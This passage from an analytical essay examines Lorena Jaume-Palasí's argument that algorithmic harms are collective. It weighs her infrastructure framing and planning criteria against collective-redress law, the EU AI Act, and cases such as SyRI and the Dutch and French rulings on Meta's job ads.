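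A current lawsuit shows how this could affect pregnant employees. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, report a claim that Meta chose whom to lay off partly by using scores that employees on protected leave could not accumulate. Meta denies this and says people made the decisions. For example, someone who completes 100 tasks a month and takes five months of maternity leave finishes the year with 700, while a colleague who works at the same rate all year finishes with 1,200. A system could rank her lower without any record of her pregnancy, and it could correct the comparison only if it had data on her leave.

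In 2023 Jaume-Palasí told Steglich that more data about Black Americans would not bring them equal treatment. She said the extra data would probably worsen the discrimination they already face in a society that imprisons them disproportionately.

The 2017 paper says that people can act more justly "the more information" they have. Taken literally, this makes the two views conflict, but they are compatible if it matters who holds the data and what they can do with it. For example, a count of police stops by ethnicity can help a court show that officers stop one group too often, while a searchable collection of that group's faces can help officers stop them more.

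Gangadharan and Niklas (2019), in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, heard both concerns when they interviewed 30 people from 28 European civil society organisations. Some wanted more data on people of African descent and Muslims, because authorities ignored their situation. Others described how Swedish police had compiled a register of Roma people, and how a data-sharing agreement led migrants in Britain to avoid the health service. One interviewee supported collecting sensitive data if it was anonymous and people categorised themselves and agreed to its use. Conditions like these would reconcile Jaume-Palasí's two positions, but she doesn't spell them out.

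They would also rule out most biometric identification, because it cannot work anonymously. When Steglich asked for a positive use of biometrics, Jaume-Palasí said she didn't think there was one, because the technology reduces people to fixed types and serves to control bodies. On this view, adding more dark-skinned faces to a police system might make it more accurate without making it fairer. The objection is much weaker for a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner, because the owner chose the feature and can turn it off.

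### Whether technology should be at the centre

Most of the people Gangadharan and Niklas interviewed between August 2017 and March 2018 had few stories about automated systems. They talked about police violence against Roma, hate speech and unequal access to services, and they traced these to racism, poverty and colonial history. Digital rights groups, by contrast, tended to speak of privacy violations that affected everyone equally. Gangadharan and Niklas therefore want to "decenter" technology, which means starting from the people whom society already disadvantages and treating software as one of many things that can harm them.

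Jaume-Palasí shares much of this. She and Spielkamp wrote that technologies keep changing while the basic structure of social conflicts hardly changes. In 2023 she called it "cosmetic" to debate the biometric systems that aid agencies use on refugees without questioning how the agencies provide aid. But her best-known argument starts from how the software sorts people into collectives, which can make a Roma register and a list of people who borrow certain cars look like the same problem. Gangadharan and Niklas distinguish the two better because they first ask what else is happening to the people on each list.

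Their interviews show what these organisations worried about, but don't measure how much harm algorithms were doing. Organisations that start from their members' experiences can also miss harms that nobody recognises. A woman who never sees an ad for a lumber job has nothing to report, and researchers had to run paid test ads to discover that Facebook was showing such ads mostly to men.

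## The collective remedies she proposes, and how others have responded

The researchers who bought the job ads could see the skew because they compared whole audiences. Jaume-Palasí thinks algorithmic systems in general should be examined this way, because she regards them as infrastructure.

### Software as infrastructure

In Revista IDEES she writes that artificial intelligence "is not a product; it is immaterial infrastructure". She means software that permanently mediates a social process, as roads mediate movement. One of her comparisons is a pedestrian light with a very short green phase, which keeps cars moving but is hard on older people. An older pedestrian notices that she has to hurry, but somebody has to study the junction to find out whether the timing keeps hundreds of people like her away from the shops across the road.

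Jaume-Palasí describes infrastructure as stable, modular, dependent on other infrastructure and impossible for a single household to supply for itself. Programmers keep changing an algorithmic system's code, but she argues that the layer it forms between people stays in place. To illustrate the moral risk of modularity, she recalls Hannah Arendt's account of Nazi administration, in which splitting mass murder into routine steps distanced officials from the outcome and left each accountable for only one step.

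The point about households counts against her claim that AI as such is infrastructure. She borrows an economist's example, in which an electricity grid is infrastructure because nobody can build their own, but bread is not because anyone can bake it. Anyone can now download an open AI model and run it at home to summarise letters, which is closer to baking bread, but nobody can run their own credit agency or job centre. Her description fits particular uses of software, especially those where an organisation makes people go through it to get something they can't easily get elsewhere.

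### Who is responsible for what

The 2017 working paper already contains much of this idea. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp divide the public side of their taxonomy into the "societal frame", through which people meet and gain access to what they share, and "collective goods", the things they share. They put services directed at individuals in a separate category.

| Category | Examples | Who has which duties |
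|---|---|---|
| Societal frame | Search engines, social networks, streets, policing | The few who control it answer for it |
| Collective goods | Knowledge, open-source software | Everyone may use and shape them, and owes something to their upkeep |
| Individual goods people choose | Fitness trackers, music apps | Mostly a matter of consent, with the rights of two parties to balance |
| Individual goods others use | Credit scores, welfare and visa tools | Specific laws bind the user, or controls on contract terms if it is a company |

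The two deny that programs can bear responsibility, so they assign it to whoever can influence a step in the process, even someone who did not design the whole. They compare this to the duty to help at the scene of an accident. The rule works well for a social network, where a few people set the ranking. They acknowledge that it works less well for open-source software with thousands of contributors.

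They also point out that the press and broadcasters have special privileges and obligations because they shape public opinion, and ask whether private owners of a societal frame should have them too. They don't say what the obligations would be.

The taxonomy classes a tool that helps welfare officials approve benefits as an individual good, which oddly puts it outside the category meant to capture collective harm. In the later essay, Jaume-Palasí lists social welfare, banking and employment among the sectors to which her account of infrastructure applies. That is more convincing, but it means the most important systems in the table's last row also belong in its first.

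### Planning criteria applied to a job centre

If software is infrastructure, she reasons, Europe already has criteria for judging it. Ministers responsible for spatial planning have met under the Council of Europe since 1970 and approved guiding principles in 2000. The EU adopted a similar framework in 1999. She derives eight criteria from this tradition:

- balance between social, economic, ecological and cultural conditions, taking account of differences between places
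- diversity
- stable access to public services, with fair opportunities
- a balanced economy
- the preservation and development of cultures
- sustainability
- defence and civil protection
- social cohesion

She does not work through an example, so here is an invented one. A public job centre serves 8,000 jobseekers in a town and 2,000 in a nearby valley, and has 1,000 training places. Training raises a person's chance of finding work by 20 percentage points in the town and by 15 in the valley, where there are fewer employers. Managers set the software to get as many people into work as possible, so it gives every place to the town, and 200 more people find work. Sharing the places in proportion to the number of jobseekers would help 190 people find work, 160 in the town and 30 in the valley.

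An individual jobseeker in the valley has almost nothing to complain about. Under the proportional scheme she would have had a one-in-ten chance of a place, and a place would have raised her chance of work by 15 percentage points, so she has lost 1.5 points. Across 2,000 people, that adds up to the 30 jobs.

An assessor applying the criterion of fair access would see this at once, because the town has 12.5 places per 100 jobseekers and the valley has none. Her criterion of balance between places would also lead the assessor to ask why training helps less in the valley. If people leave because they can't retrain, employers may follow them, and next year's data will make the valley look like an even worse investment. The assessor might then recommend a bus line or help for local firms alongside the training places.

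Social cohesion is harder to apply because Jaume-Palasí gives no measure of it and doesn't say how much loss would be unacceptable. The centre could check whether people in the valley stop registering, or ask them whether they still regard it as their job centre.

The criteria therefore reveal a loss that examining individual cases would probably miss, but they don't show whether the valley's 30 jobs are worth 10 fewer overall. She recognises that a system optimises for one value at the expense of others, yet she doesn't rank the eight criteria or say who would carry out the assessment and what would happen if a system failed it. The two European planning documents don't fill this gap because neither is legally binding, whereas a local planning authority can hear objections and refuse permission to build.

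### Acting for a group in court

Neither the 2017 paper nor the Revista IDEES essay proposes group lawsuits. In the essay, Jaume-Palasí complains that most democracies assess harm and provide redress "merely on an individual level". This could lead to an argument for collective redress, meaning legal procedures in which a body or group acts for many affected people at once, but she goes on to discuss planning criteria and the public interest instead.

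Labour law, one of the exceptions she allows, already lets bodies such as unions and works councils act for a group, though she doesn't mention them. The EU has since built on this. Its 2024 AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, requires delivery and taxi platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about automated management. The Dutch article *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie* (2024) examines how workers' organisations can use provisions like these against algorithmic discrimination.

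Outside the workplace, the main route to collective redress is data protection law. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them. Member states may also let such organisations act without being asked. Episcopo, van Duin and Jonkers explain in *Towards Collective Redress for Data Harms under the GDPR* (2025) that the EU Court of Justice has allowed an organisation to use this second option without showing that a company infringed a specific person's rights. The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let qualified organisations sue traders on behalf of consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR.

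Countries can choose whether consumers must join such a claim for compensation (opt-in) or belong to it unless they leave (opt-out). The choice matters when losses are small, like the lender's extra €95 per borrower. If the lender had broken the law and one in ten of the 352 who overpaid joined an opt-in claim, it would owe about €3,300, compared with about €33,000 in an opt-out claim that nobody left.

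Episcopo and her co-authors want opt-out claims and argue that existing law permits them. Their stronger claim is that a collective action can reveal harm that no individual case would show. They compare mass data violations to a tsunami, which can't be seen by looking only at the water molecules. For example, a single rejected loan application looks like a bank's ordinary discretion, but a court can recognize the harm when it sees a thousand of them.

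This is close to Jaume-Palasí's image of the trees and the forest, but narrower. They focus on harms that people suffer as members of a group, such as a company's growing ability to predict their behaviour. They leave aside broader social harms, such as threats to democracy, because these often fall outside private law. A court could therefore compensate the borrowers in full without addressing the decline of their district. The valley's jobseekers could not claim even compensation under the directive, since a job centre allocating public training places isn't a trader and they aren't its consumers.

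### The AI Act and affected groups

The AI Act comes closer to the assessment she wants. Before a public authority first uses most kinds of high-risk system, including tools for deciding on welfare benefits, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights and identify the groups likely to be affected. Anyone who believes the Act has been broken can complain to a supervisory authority, but the right to an explanation belongs to the individual the decision is about.

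The job centre could comply with all this and still overlook the problem. It could list the valley's jobseekers as an affected group, but it would then have to ask which of their fundamental rights was at risk, and there is no fundamental right to one of the 1,000 training places. This illustrates Jaume-Palasí's point that social impact needs different questions from those about fundamental rights.

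In *Algorithms Aren't Neutral* (2026), Karagianni also points out that regulators decide in advance which categories of system count as high-risk, and that once a system is in use, affected communities have few ways to trigger a new assessment or demand a remedy outside those categories. The timetable is also a problem, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for systems like the job centre's from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest.

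### What organisations have achieved

Some organisations have used individual rights to change whole systems. Dencik (2025), in *'Rescuing' data justice?*, recalls how Dutch civil society groups campaigned against SyRI, a data-driven system used in the welfare sector, and won in court because it infringed human rights. Dencik thinks European responses to data-driven technology overemphasise individuals and markets. But the judgment protected everyone SyRI might have flagged, including people who had never heard of it.

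A French case is testing the same approach. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) and other organisations are challenging the system that the family benefits fund uses to select households for checks. They argue that the system breaches the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, is disproportionate, and discriminates directly and indirectly. La Quadrature du Net lists AlgorithmWatch among the participants, though this is not evidence of Jaume-Palasí's own view of the case.

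A Dutch lawsuit against Meta concerns what she and Spielkamp would call a societal frame. EU law requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta offered one but did not display it prominently, and the app switched back to the profiled feed after the user closed it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, claiming in its summons to represent all Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram and, in effect, every resident of the Netherlands, including its voters. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to change the design, a remedy that didn't require calculating anyone's loss.

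### The Dutch decision on Meta's job ads

The clearest test of a complaint without an individual victim is a case that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, decided on 18 February 2025. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights organisation, brought the case with the campaign group Global Witness.

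Global Witness had placed ads for real jobs on Facebook in several countries in 2022 and 2023. Men received 90.9% of the views of ads for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women received 78.6% of the views of ads for stereotypically female jobs, such as preschool teacher. These figures created a presumption of discrimination that Meta had to rebut. Meta acknowledged that its algorithm could use data on gender but did not refute that this could promote stereotypes. The institute found indirect gender discrimination.

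The organisation could therefore compare groups without identifying a woman who had missed a job, and the burden of proof moved to the company. Berty Bannor of the foundation's legal bureau told CNN that Dutch users now had "an accessible mechanism" for holding companies like Meta accountable.

France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, reached the same conclusion that October. According to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, two women's organisations had complained, and the Defender gave Meta three months to act. Meta rejected the ruling, according to the headline of Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body can force Meta to comply. They may gain stronger powers, because two EU directives that member states had to implement by June 2026 require equality bodies to have some way of acting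 in court.

These decisions contradict Jaume-Palasí's broad statement that redress exists only for individuals. They fit her narrower statement much better, because they concern access to work, which is close to the field she treats as an exception. They also concern gender, a widely recognised and legally protected category. The suburban mothers who borrow certain cars have neither a foundation nor a protected ground to rely on.

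### Whether existing law is enough

Many fields of law already deal with harm to groups, including equality, consumer and employment law, so new collective rights may be unnecessary. Tennison, in *Does the law allow non data subjects to challenge algorithmic harms?*, reports an attempt to test this. Her organisation, Connected by Data, commissioned the law firm AWO to analyse three hypothetical cases in the UK in which the software did not process data about the people it affected:

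- Police send patrols to certain neighbourhoods on the basis of past crime data, and officers there stop and search more people.
- A train company uses past data to set surge prices that disadvantage passengers.
- A social media company removes legitimate posts, to the detriment of people interested in LGBTQ+ or non-English content.

AWO found that the law gave less protection to people whose data the software did not use, and that it left gaps where harm was indirect and diffuse. People would also struggle to find out how the software worked, and the law limits who can bring a claim. The police example resembles the German burglary forecasts, so the result supports what Jaume-Palasí says about anonymous data. However, the evidence is a legal opinion on three hypothetical cases in one country, and Connected by Data had an interest in the result because it works on giving communities more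 say over data.

Even where a procedure exists, it may be collective only in name. Hakkarainen (2021), in *Naming something collective does not make it so*, defines collective legal action as resolving many similar injustices in one proceeding. Such action bundles individual claims, and people must usually belong to a legally recognised group to join, but software keeps producing groups that the law does not recognise. Hakkarainen also criticises "methodological individualism" in law, but does not cite Jaume-Palasí and seems to have reached the point independently, through feminist legal theory.

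Hakkarainen proposes that public authorities oversee systems before they do harm, so that the people affected don't have to discover the discrimination themselves. She admits that this is only a sketch. Her proposal would supply an authority with the power to apply Jaume-Palasí's criteria, which lack one. She adds that the process can't be entirely collective, because the person seeking justice would then be overlooked.

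Jaume-Palasí herself provides some evidence against her pessimism about existing procedures. A Finnish tribunal found unlawful discrimination when a credit-scoring system refused a man credit based on a combination of traits, including gender, age and place of residence. That combination is very close to the invented lender's profile, and existing law was able to deal with it.

### When a majority speaks for the group

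Lubin (2023), in *Collective Data Rights and Their Possible Abuse*, worries about the opposite danger, that collective rights might be too useful to people who would abuse them. A group right requires someone to decide who belongs to the group, and because online groups are partly arbitrary, whoever decides can use the boundary against a minority. He points to China, which invokes sovereignty as a collective interest while tracking Uyghurs with face scans and compulsory DNA samples. He wants collective rights to supplement individual rights rather than replace them.

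The same problem could arise in a milder form at the job centre. If all 10,000 jobseekers held a joint right over the software and decided by vote, the 8,000 in the town could keep every training place for themselves and correctly say that this produced the most jobs.

Jaume-Palasí can answer part of this. She proposes criteria for assessing systems rather than group rights, so nobody has to decide who belongs to the group before an assessment begins. Her criteria include cohesion, but also diversity and fair access, which both count against the town. In the 2017 paper, she and Spielkamp also keep the traditional role of basic rights as a defence against the state.

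But a government could use "social cohesion" against a minority as easily as it could use "sovereignty", for example by claiming that a district with many migrants threatens cohesion. Jaume-Palasí's account of rights as a means of making society possible doesn't rule this out, because a government can argue that society now needs fewer rights. Lubin's condition, that collective protection must build on a minimum of individual rights, would block that argument. Jaume-Palasí's planning criteria don't conflict with this condition, and she would do well to adopt it explicitly.

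### Direct responses to her work

Lubin, Hakkarainen, and Episcopo and her co-authors all write about collective harm without engaging with Jaume-Palasí. Two of these works discuss Viljoen's account of data relations instead. Antonio Vetrò posted a passage from Jaume-Palasí's 2019 article to a mailing list at the Polytechnic University of Turin. The passage states her central claim, and he added no comment. No critic appears to have published a detailed rebuttal of her argument.
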